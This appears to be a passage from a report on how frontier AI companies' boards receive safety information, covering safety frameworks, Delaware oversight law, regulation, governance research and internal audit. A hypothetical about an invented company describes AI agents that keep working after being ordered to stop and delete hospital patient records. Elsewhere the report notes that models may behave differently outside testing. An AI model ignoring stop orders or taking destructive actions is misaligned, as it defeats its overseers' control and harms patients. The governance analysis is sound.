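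Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They graded documents, so a careless company with a good drafter will score higher than a careful one that publishes little. xAI promised to share its test results and then released its model Grok 4 without the usual safety document. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic and Meta have both since replaced the versions that the researchers graded.

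### What the frameworks promise directors

The table compares the five main companies. Its entries for Google DeepMind and xAI rely on Stelling and colleagues, who graded version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and the August 2025 version of xAI's.

| Company | What reaches the board | When | From whom | Can management edit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Visibility into processes", and any report the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) requires | No schedule | The company's leaders | Yes |
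| Anthropic | Risk reports, the decisions based on them, and staff feedback | Promptly after executives approve a report, so every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, but at least 200 employees see the unredacted report |
| Google DeepMind | No specific report; unnamed governance bodies review changes to the framework | No schedule | Unspecified | No rule |
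| Meta | No specific report; the board oversees compliance in general | No schedule | Unspecified | No rule |
| xAI | No specific report | No schedule | Unspecified | No rule |

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, testers compile their results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report then describes the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members and chair are appointed by the company's leaders. The group sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

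The SSC has no fixed place in this chain, and no test result automatically goes to it, though it can review decisions and require reports from the leaders. The board can reverse a decision. Before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) also confirmed that the committee can delay a release. OpenAI once planned to send the advisory group's recommendations to the leaders and the board at the same time, but the current process sends them to the leaders.

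A committee can still learn a lot from its right to require reports if it knows what to ask for. OpenAI promises to document the reports that the advisory group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasons. The SSC could ask for that whole file after every launch instead of a summary. This would give it something close to a list of completed tests. In Dye's model, such a list stops a manager from hiding a result by pretending it never existed. The file would not reveal a test that staff ran but left out of their report.

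In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it described as an account of how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). Under it, OpenAI presents material changes in the framework to the SSC. The company also assesses every year whether the framework is still adequate, and draws up a plan if it finds that it has broken its European commitments. It does not promise to show the directors its findings about whether staff followed the rules.

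These arrangements faced a serious test last summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company decided its Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also set up a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams to the most serious warnings. If they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. The announcement does not mention the board. The SSC may well have known everything, but the public cannot tell, and OpenAI's written rules did not require anyone to inform the committee.

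Anthropic's rules are much more specific. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, internal experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. They then send the report, their decision and the colleagues' feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A researcher's objection can therefore reach the directors even if both executives reject it. The executives can change the report before they approve it, but at least 200 employees read the final text, and any who remembered a bad result might notice if it had been removed.

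The weakness is that the directors receive the report after the executives have decided. They must approve a report in advance only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. Requiring approval in that case is sensible, because the argument is convenient for any company that wants to go ahead. The policy does not specify who judges whether a report relies on the argument heavily enough to require approval.

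Regular reports can also arrive late. Each describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later. A model that Anthropic releases the day after one report's cut-off date might not appear in a regular report for about seven months. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner for models that are significantly more capable or dangerous than earlier ones. Under the older version of the policy, which Stelling and colleagues graded, the trust received each deployment decision and its supporting report before Anthropic went ahead. The current policy instead schedules regular reports by date.

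Anthropic (2026) says that in return, as of April, the trust can request an outside review of a risk report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. The board gets a quarterly update on alleged breaches of the policy, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. The unsubstantiated allegations matter because directors who see only confirmed complaints cannot tell whether the investigators are dismissing too many.

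Google DeepMind's framework has become vaguer about governance. Version 2.0 named three internal councils with a role in governance, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", according to Stelling and colleagues. A director of Alphabet, the parent company, could not learn from either description what to expect. xAI also loosened its wording in 2025, replacing "would" with "may" in several promises.

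Meta published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls it "significantly updated and more rigorous". Much of the framework fits that description, including its detailed promises about public reports, such as disclosing changes to training that make a model's reasoning harder to follow. However, it has only one sentence for directors, about overseeing product and regulatory compliance. The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessments and reports to the chief AI officer, who approves the launch. Staff complaints about breaches go to both of them and to an internal governance team, so a complaint about either executive would go to that executive.

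A company may not keep even a precise commitment. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic's own review found a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But a director would not notice a missing technique, because a model that testers have not pushed hard enough produces a reassuring score. Anthropic now commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the reviewers do not judge the quality of the tests.

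### The duty to keep a reporting system

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, but they can't opt out of the law that governs their directors. That is Delaware law for OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic and Alphabet, and Texas law for SpaceX, which now owns xAI and moved its registration to Texas in 2024.

The Delaware rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Stockholders argued that the directors should have known about the payments. Chancellor William Allen, who approved a small settlement, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. They are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, and Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

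Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2006 and described two ways to break it. Directors can set up no reporting system at all, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore it, for instance by disregarding red flags. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job, so honest incompetence does not break the rule.

For years almost every such claim failed. An exception came in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had spread listeria and killed three people. Managers had received several worrying reports about contamination, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, no committee responsible for it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers briefed the directors on operations. The Delaware Supreme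 Court found this insufficient. Because Blue Bell sold only ice cream, the court considered food safety "mission critical" and held that the directors had to make some effort of their own to monitor it.

### What Boeing's board did not hear

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Stockholders obtained more than 600,000 pages of company records and sued the directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' specific allegations are true, so the ruling describes allegations that had not been proved at trial.

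On that account, Boeing's directors lacked almost every ordinary means of learning about aircraft safety:

- No committee was responsible for it. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk.
- The board had no regular time set aside to discuss it.
- Managers had no obligation to report on it. They did so when they chose, and what they sent was mostly favourable or about business strategy.
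- Employees complained to managers about safety, and nothing carried those complaints to the board.

The directors did not hold a call about the first crash until more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own until regulators had finished. Zurn held that the plaintiffs had a case on both grounds, because the board had no system for monitoring safety and had then ignored the clear warning of the first crash.

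Boeing had a strong incentive to hand over any documents that showed its directors discussing safety. The records contained no regular discussion, so Zurn inferred that there had been none. The sceptical buyer in Milgrom's model reasons in the same way, assuming that a seller who withholds information has something unfavourable to hide. A board that expects judges to reason like this has a motive to ask for safety reports and keep the minutes.

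Zurn also had to find signs that the directors knew they were falling short. Some came from the lead director, David Calhoun, who had told journalists that the board met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and considered grounding the aircraft. The plaintiffs said both claims were false. Claiming credit for these steps suggested that the directors knew a proper board would have taken them.

Boeing settled two months later for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. It also agreed to add a director with safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson employees could approach. No court decided whether the directors were liable.

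### The same test at an invented AI company

Suppose a Delaware company called Larkfield sells AI agents to hospitals. One night the agents delete patient records at several hospitals, and people die. Months earlier, the head of safety had sent the chief technology officer two memos warning that the agents sometimes kept working after being ordered to stop. Larkfield's seven directors met six times a year but never discussed model safety. The chief executive mentioned it to them once, to say that a launch had passed review. The company loses $900 million, and a stockholder wants the directors to repay it.

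1. She asks to inspect the company's records. Since Delaware changed its law in March 2025, stockholders mostly get formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so she may never see the two memos. For this claim, the silence of the minutes is more useful to her.
2. She must show that she may sue at all. The claim belongs to Larkfield, so its board would normally decide whether to bring it. She needs specific facts showing that at least four of the seven directors could not decide fairly, usually because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves.
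3. She argues that the risk was central to the business. Larkfield sells nothing but agents, so this should be easy.
4. She shows that the board made no real effort to monitor it. Larkfield had no safety committee, no regular discussion and no reporting rule, much like Boeing.
5. She must show bad faith, which is where most claims fail. Her best evidence could be Larkfield's own safety framework. If the directors approved a document that promised board oversight and then never asked for a report, they can hardly argue that the idea had not occurred to them.

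The judge may also ask whether Larkfield broke a law or only took a business risk that turned out badly. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a similar claim against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, but a committee was responsible for the subject, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke any law on it. AI companies were in a similar position until California required the largest of them to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A launch that breaks the framework may now also break the law, which should strengthen claims like this one.

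If Larkfield's board instead had a safety committee that met every quarter and looked at a slide with a row of green boxes, the stockholder would probably lose. The directors would have set up a reporting system, and they couldn't have consciously ignored two memos that never reached them. Delaware law punishes a board for having no reporting system or for ignoring what the system reports, but hardly at all for having a system that reports very little. A cautious lawyer might even see some advantage in such a system, because directors could later be accused of ignoring any warning that reached them.

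The McDonald's ruling of January 2023 closes part of this gap. Stockholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, usually within their own area of responsibility, and that this includes reporting red flags upwards. He dismissed the case about five weeks later because he concluded that the directors had responded to the problem, but his ruling on officers' duties still stands. At Larkfield, the duty would apply to the chief technology officer, who kept two memos about the company's only product from the board. A stockholder would still have to prove bad faith, and an officer who honestly thought the problem was minor would not be liable.

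These claims are too rare and too slow for a board to learn from them what good information looks like. Judges dismiss most of them and companies tend to settle the rest, so courts seldom decide whether a particular reporting system was adequate. Any money goes to the company, not to the patients' families. The claims also need stockholders to bring them. In 2023 OpenAI's directors depended on ad hoc reports from management, much as Boeing's had, but they sat on the board of a charity, which had no stockholders to sue them.

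### Rules in Europe, California and New York

The European Union comes closest to prescribing how safety information should reach a board. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that under commitment 8 of the code, a company must define who is responsible for assessing its risk processes, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

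The code separates oversight of severe risks from ownership, monitoring and assurance. A company can assign oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body. The executive who monitors the risks should not also run research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit should assure the overseers that the controls are adequate. The code also calls for the people with these responsibilities to have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, which is more than any of the five companies' frameworks promises its directors.

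Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains commitment 8, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements, but can choose another way of doing so. The Act's duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

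The code leaves companies considerable room, as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows. Under the framework, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees these risks for European purposes. This makes legal sense because the Irish company provides the models in Europe. But OpenAI trains and tests its models elsewhere, and the Irish directors are one more step away from the people who run the tests. The framework does not describe what information they receive, other than material changes to the framework itself.

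California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A developer that trains the largest models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the law does not specify what these should be or mention a board in connection with them. OpenAI's description is close to circular. It says its practices are "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

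The clearest duty to inform directors is in the same law's whistleblower provisions. A large developer must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and at least once a quarter it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. Management cannot lawfully withhold a report from the board on the grounds that the matter is operational. But the duty covers only what employees choose to report, and they may never report a worrying test result that everyone handles properly.

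New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require companies to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. As in California, companies largely decide the board's role, so state officials could have a stronger right than a company's own directors to be told promptly about an incident.

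### The attorneys general and OpenAI's safety committee

The strongest legal terms apply only to OpenAI. Because it was founded as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to oppose its 2025 plan to reorganise its business. In October 2025, they agreed not to do so in return for conditions, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

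OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is below the danger thresholds in the company's framework. On safety and security questions, the operating company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' returns. The committee's chair cannot sit on the operating company's board.

These terms are considerably stronger than the Preparedness Framework because a state official can enforce them, whereas OpenAI can rewrite the framework. The power to halt a release even below the thresholds is especially useful, since the committee doesn't have to argue about whether a model has technically crossed one. A committee that doubted a set of results could refuse to allow the launch until it had seen the logs.

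The conditions on information are weaker than those on power. The chair can see the safety information that the company's directors get, but OpenAI's frameworks do not require management to send those directors any particular test result. The committee can require more information from the company's leaders, but it must first suspect there is something to ask about.

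## Studies of boards, auditors and employee reports in other companies, and surveys of AI experts

OpenAI's safety committee can demand reports from management, but there are too few AI companies to show statistically whether such powers leave their directors better informed. Economists and accounting researchers have studied thousands of other companies, mostly publicly traded American ones, and have mainly measured profits, accounting quality and fraud.

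### Forcing companies to add outside directors

It is hard to tell what outside directors achieve by comparing companies with many of them to companies with few. A company in trouble may appoint outsiders to reassure investors, and outside directors would then be correlated with poor results they did not cause.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, American regulators unintentionally created a better test. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and in 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on the board. Researchers could then compare companies that already complied with those that had to find new directors.

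Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used the rules in this way and found that adding outsiders improved a company's performance when information about the company was easy to acquire, and worsened it when information was hard to acquire. Directors who cannot tell good plans from bad ones may block good ones too. The study also found that companies chose their boards as if they understood that the effect of outsiders depended on access to information.

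That result is worrying for AI companies because their safety information is secret, quickly out of date and hard to interpret. If it applies to them, adding another independent director could do harm unless the company also makes it easier for directors to learn the facts.

Chen, Cheng and Wang (2015), in *Does increased board independence reduce earnings management?*, found a similar pattern in company accounts. Earnings management means using the discretion in accounting rules to make profits look better or smoother. The sample was 1,587 companies between 2000 and 2005, according to *Enhanced board independence reduces earnings management* (2014), a summary from SMU, the Singapore university where two of the authors taught. Despite the summary's title, companies that had to add independent directors did not, on average, reduce earnings management significantly more than other companies.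 Only those where information was easy to acquire did so. Researchers can't directly observe how easy information is to acquire, so they use proxies, and Chen and colleagues got similar results with alternative ones.

Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, re-examined the study by Duchin and colleagues and found a serious problem. Duchin and colleagues had used whether a company already met the new requirements in 2000, before the rules existed, to predict how much its board would change. This method works only if the companies that had to change were otherwise like those that did not. If the first group contained more young technology companies, for example, their profits might have fallen because of the dot-com crash, and the method would have wrongly attributed the fall to the new directors. When Atanasov and Black compared only similar companies, meeting the requirements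 in 2000 no longer significantly predicted board changes, so it could not be used to estimate the effects of those changes. The two groups had also followed different trends before the rules arrived.

The dispute dates back to at least 2015, when Duchin and colleagues posted a reply, cited in *The Trouble with Instruments*, to an earlier version of the critique. Atanasov and Black add that the problem also affects other papers that rely on the same rule changes. It remains plausible that outsiders need information they can get easily, and economic theory supports this, but the statistical evidence is much weaker than it looked in 2010.

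### Whether companies become more open

Management can make a company easier or harder to understand, so the difficulty of getting information about it is not necessarily fixed. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, tested whether companies became more open when stock exchanges made them appoint more independent directors. They measured information asymmetry from share trading. Dealers leave a wider gap between their buying and selling prices when they fear that a customer knows more than they do, and researchers can estimate how much of the gap comes from this fear.

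Among 1,849 companies, a typical forced increase of 18 percentage points in the share of independent directors reduced this part of the gap by about 6%, for example from 10 cents a share to 9.4 cents. Managers also published forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the companies. Some of the improvement came before the new directors arrived, perhaps because good candidates would not join a company they could not understand.

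Where the chief executive was hard to remove, however, management's forecasts became less precise, and to some extent less frequent, after the board became more independent. The study did not find that having such a chief executive significantly changed its other measures of openness. Armstrong and colleagues judged how hard chief executives were to remove partly by how many of the independent directors had joined during their tenure. By that measure Altman is hard to remove, since nearly all of OpenAI's independent directors joined after he became chief executive.

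These measures also concern what the public learns. If an AI company gave its directors every test log but published nothing, share prices would not show whether the directors had received the logs. The study also relies on the 2003 listing rules, so it may share some of the weaknesses that Atanasov and Black identified.

Tosun (2021), in *Changes in corporate governance*, used the same rules to compare listed American companies that had to make their boards more independent with those that had chosen to do so, using data from 1998 to 2009. Return on assets, asset turnover and sales growth all fell in the companies that had to change. The declines were larger in high-tech companies and those that spent heavily on research, two groups that include every frontier AI company.

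Tosun found that business risk rose in companies that had to change their boards to meet rules on director independence, although other research on the same rules found that such companies' results became less variable. One of Tosun's explanations for the rise is that some companies complied by choosing outsiders who would not object to risky plans. A company can evidently satisfy an independence rule with directors who ask few questions, but the evidence does not establish how often this happens.

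### Committees and departing directors

OpenAI, Anthropic and many other companies give difficult subjects to a board committee. A committee can spend more time on safety than the full board can, but its work may also separate its members from the people who know most.

Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, found that boards monitored better but gave weaker strategic advice when most of their independent directors served on at least two of the three main committees. These boards overpaid executives less, were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, and allowed less earnings management. Companies choose how to staff their committees, so the heavy committee workload may not have caused the better monitoring or the weaker advice.

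In *Death by Committee?* (2016), Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin studied the spread of committees made up entirely of independent directors after the reforms of the early 2000s. They found signs that these committees had created barriers between independent directors and the executives on the board. Tobin's *q*, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets, fell by an average of 4.1%. Much else changed for American companies in those years, so the committees may not explain the whole fall.

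OpenAI has good reason to keep Altman off its safety committee, but if Adams and colleagues are right, the committee needs another regular way to hear from people inside the company.

Directors may sometimes know more than they disclose. In *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz found that after outside directors left unexpectedly, companies had worse results and were more likely to suffer an extreme fall in share price, correct their published accounts or face a lawsuit for securities fraud. They argue that directors who expect bad news have a reason to leave before it damages their reputations. If so, a board can lose its best-informed outsiders just when it most needs them. An unexplained resignation from a safety committee would be worth asking about, though directors also leave for ordinary reasons.

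### Internal audit

Internal auditors are supposed to tell the board whether it can believe management's reports. In "Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?" (2015), Matthew Ege used survey data from the Institute of Internal Auditors to build a combined score for the quality of companies' internal audit. Companies with higher scores were less likely to have a case of management misconduct, even after Ege controlled for the quality of their boards, audit committees and outside auditors.

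This is encouraging, but it may only reflect that good managers pay for good auditors. Suppose internal audit has no effect. Of 1,000 companies, half are well run and each have a 2% chance of misconduct, and half are badly run and each have a 6% chance. Four in five of the well-run companies have strong internal audit, compared with one in five of the badly run ones.

| Internal audit | Well-run companies | Badly run companies | Expected cases of misconduct | Rate |
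|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 400 | 100 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 2.8% |
| Weak | 100 | 400 | 2 + 24 = 26 | 5.2% |

Misconduct is almost twice as common in companies with weak audit. This could be true even if auditors prevented no misconduct, because well-run companies may have both better audit and less misconduct. Ege's controls account for some of the differences in how well companies are run, but no survey measures all of them.

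In his article arguing for internal audit at AI companies, Schuett lists other studies that link it with better financial performance, stronger controls, lower perceived risk and better fraud prevention. These are associations too, and some of the outcomes are ambiguous. One of the fraud studies, by Paul Coram, Colin Ferguson and Robyn Moroney, found that organisations with internal audit were more likely to detect fraud and report it themselves. A board should want this, but a simple count of known frauds would make those organisations look worse.

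Without further evidence, it is harder to tell whether lower perceived risk is a good result. Managers may worry less after an audit because the auditors fixed a problem, or because a clean report wrongly reassured them. False reassurance would be dangerous in an AI company, because an auditor could confirm that staff ran every test in the safety framework without noticing that the tests were too easy. Schuett acknowledges that few people are expert in both AI and internal audit, and that senior managers can gain informal influence over formally independent auditors.

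### Reports from employees

Employees often learn of wrongdoing before the people whose job is to look for it. In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market.

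Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare also differs in other ways. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said that after speaking up they lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

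The study could count only discovered frauds. It also leaves out the best outcome for a board, in which an employee tells a director early and the director stops the fraud without anyone outside the company ever hearing of it.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed more than a million internal reports for "Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems" (2020). The reports came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other businesses. Greater hotline use was associated with fewer lawsuits and lower fines. An increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average company to one in the top sixth, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

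The result is more persuasive because one might expect the opposite, since a company with more wrongdoing has more to report. But staff may report more where managers already listen to them, and that listening may also be what keeps these companies out of court. All the companies were also customers of one hotline provider.

If the quarterly update that California's law requires contains no employee reports, there might be nothing wrong, or employees might not trust the reporting system. A director could learn more by also asking how many staff know that the system exists.

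### What AI experts favoured in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what AI companies should do. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and other organisations, and 51 (55%) replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and took a median of 11 minutes.

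On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. The most popular proposals, including tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models, had 98% support. Average agreement was higher among respondents from AI companies (1.54) than among those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16), though the differences on individual statements were not significant.

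The proposals for a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team were less popular than the technical ones, but not controversial. None was among the five statements with the highest average scores or the five with the lowest, so each averaged between 0.9 and 1.8. They were also not on the lists of statements that drew the most disagreement, the most neutral answers or the most "I don't know" answers. Their share of each type of answer could therefore be no higher than the lowest figure on the corresponding list, so at least 61% of respondents must have agreed with each proposal.

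More than a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, the highest share for any item in the survey. Enterprise risk management means managing all of a company's risks together, and it is standard in large companies. Because many of these AI experts apparently had no opinion on it, their support for internal audit is weaker evidence than their support for testing models.

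*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* acknowledges that the abstract wording of the statements probably increased agreement. Supporting internal audit in principle is easier than deciding whether auditors should be able to read a chief executive's messages or delay a launch. The researchers also chose whom to invite, partly based on who was available and willing, so the percentages do not describe AI experts in general.

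The answers date from spring 2023, before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and before the main companies published safety frameworks. Support from AI company staff did not quickly lead to action, since Schuett later found no sign that any frontier developer had set up an internal audit function.

### How far the results apply to dangerous models

Studies that measure profit can be misleading about safety. If directors delay a dangerous model by three months, the company may lose revenue and its share price may fall. Duchin and colleagues or Tosun would record worse performance, even though people the model might have harmed would be better off. Evidence that independent directors reduce profits at high-tech companies and raise them elsewhere therefore does not show how they affect safety.

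Fraud is a closer comparison because it also involves managers who keep bad news from the board. But somebody who commits fraud usually knows about it, and the money can be traced. With a dangerous model, there may be no guilty person and no record of the danger, because nobody has run the test that would reveal it. Hotlines and auditors help much less in that case, unless the auditors also check which tests the company chose not to run.

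The findings on employees probably carry over best, because in AI companies, too, the people who do the work see problems first. The financial incentives may carry over less well. A whistleblower who reports healthcare fraud can claim a share of the money recovered, but when a researcher prevents a disaster, there may be no money to recover, and the researcher may never be able to prove that the disaster would have happened.

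Severe accidents are also too rare to study with these methods. Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a well-informed board would halve it. A study with the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm) would need about 4,700 years of records from companies with such boards and another 4,700 from companies without them. Five companies would take more than 1,800 years to produce that many records.

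Researchers could instead study more common failures, such as late tests, skipped reviews and warnings that never reached a director. These would provide enough cases within a few years if companies recorded them honestly. But a board might become very good at preventing missed deadlines and still not know that a model can do something nobody thought to test.

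## Technical information that reaches the board without passing through management

Safety information can bypass management only if somebody outside management collects it. In most large companies, internal auditors do this. They are the third line in the Three Lines Model, after the people who run the business and the specialists who advise and challenge them. An audit unit takes time and money to build, so a board might also consider smaller steps, such as hiring a few researchers of its own or meeting the head of safety without the chief executive.

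### What makes an auditor independent

The Three Lines Model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association. In the current version, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and provides the resources for it. The head reports mainly to the board and can meet with it without managers present. Auditors have "unfettered access" to the people and data they need. They make no management decisions and do not vouch for work they were recently responsible for.

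The model has no rule about who sets the audit head's pay, and it lets the head report to a senior manager on administrative matters. If that manager decides the bonus, the head has a reason to soften a finding, even though only the board can dismiss the head. Directors could avoid this by setting the pay themselves. They also need to control the unit's budget, because a manager who can't fire the auditors could still leave them short of staff. Wolters Kluwer (2024), a company that sells audit software, lists approving the budget among the board's tasks in its summary of the IIA's newer standards.

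Schuett argues that frontier AI companies need an internal audit unit because executives may tell directors only what they want to hear. When a chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, the head of audit can tell directors how far to trust that report, for example by warning that the company's method for measuring risk is flawed.

Safety tests would give auditors plenty to examine. Schuett gives four reasons why their results can mislead:

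- Staff may never test for a particular capability.
- A model may behave differently outside the laboratory.
- The people who test a model are often the people who built it.
- Most tests record what a model does without explaining why.

Auditors could review how staff choose their tests, and sit in on discussions of the results to challenge overly optimistic interpretations. They could also try to predict later test results from earlier ones. If their predictions were poor, directors would have reason to doubt that the tests show how the model will behave once deployed.

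Auditors might also notice when a company follows its safety framework only superficially. In these frameworks, companies often promise to pause if their safeguards are too weak, but a pause is so expensive that the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate.

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require auditors to seek evidence for management's statements rather than trust them. If management refuses access, the head of audit must explain the consequences, and may conclude that the unit cannot meet the standards and document why. This creates a useful record, but only the board can make management grant access.

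Formal independence may also fail in practice, because auditors work alongside senior managers every day and may want another job in the company. OpenAI's recent advertisements for senior auditors also offer equity, so an auditor could gain financially from a launch that goes ahead on time. A disaster would reduce the value of that equity, but may seem remote compared with next month's launch.

Schuett accepts that auditors slow a company down, which some executives will object to. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. But he argues that rushing is expensive too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Those mistakes were embarrassing rather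 than dangerous, however, and investors saw them immediately. Investors may not punish a company for skipping a safety test if nothing goes wrong, so the commercial case for delay is weaker than the public-interest case.

### What auditors check, and who does the checking

Gomez and colleagues work out how an AI company could set up internal audit, beginning with three kinds of audit.

A model-level audit examines the model itself, including whether tests for dangerous capabilities are accurate and whether filters block harmful answers. It gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards.

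A system-level audit covers the controls around the model, such as who can copy it and whether staff would notice misuse. Auditors can use established methods from computer security, and their findings stay valid longer. However, auditors who learn whether staff would catch a dangerous use of the model may still not know how often the model would help with one.

A governance-level audit checks whether the right people made decisions with the right information. It is the cheapest and least disruptive kind of audit because it relies mainly on interviews and documents, but good paperwork can hide a technical failure. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that in 2017 had risk registers and written procedures but failed to fix a known software flaw, which hackers then used. An AI company that wants to save money will probably start with governance audits,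 although these are the least likely to uncover a near miss in a researcher's notes.

The company must also decide whether employees or an outside firm should do the internal audit work. Employees know the company's systems and can stay inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may accuse them of lacking independence. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows the company less well, and the company has to share secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

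Few people understand both AI and auditing, so Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Hiring from the company's own safety team would be the quickest way to find technical skill, but someone who designed the hacking tests last year cannot independently audit them this year. Outside specialists can audit those tests until enough time has passed for the former safety team member to do it independently.

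### How often auditors look, and how much they see

Most industries audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a company at that pace would replace its model about three times between annual audits. Annual audits still suit rules and committees, which change more slowly.

Auditing the same area every quarter would give fresher results but would take safety staff away from testing to answer auditors' questions. A quick review after an incident takes six to eight weeks and offers less certainty. Software can check some controls continuously, such as whether the company is keeping its logs, but the software itself needs checking. OpenAI wants its auditors to use AI in their testing and monitoring. If they use OpenAI's models to examine OpenAI's models, the auditing tool may share the faults it is supposed to find.

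The audit plan needs revising more often than the audits do, and revising it takes little effort. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people still closely directed the cyberattacks in which criminals used its model. By November, it had found a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. An audit plan written in August would have given too little weight to the danger of attacks carried out mostly by AI.

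Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors might need into four levels:

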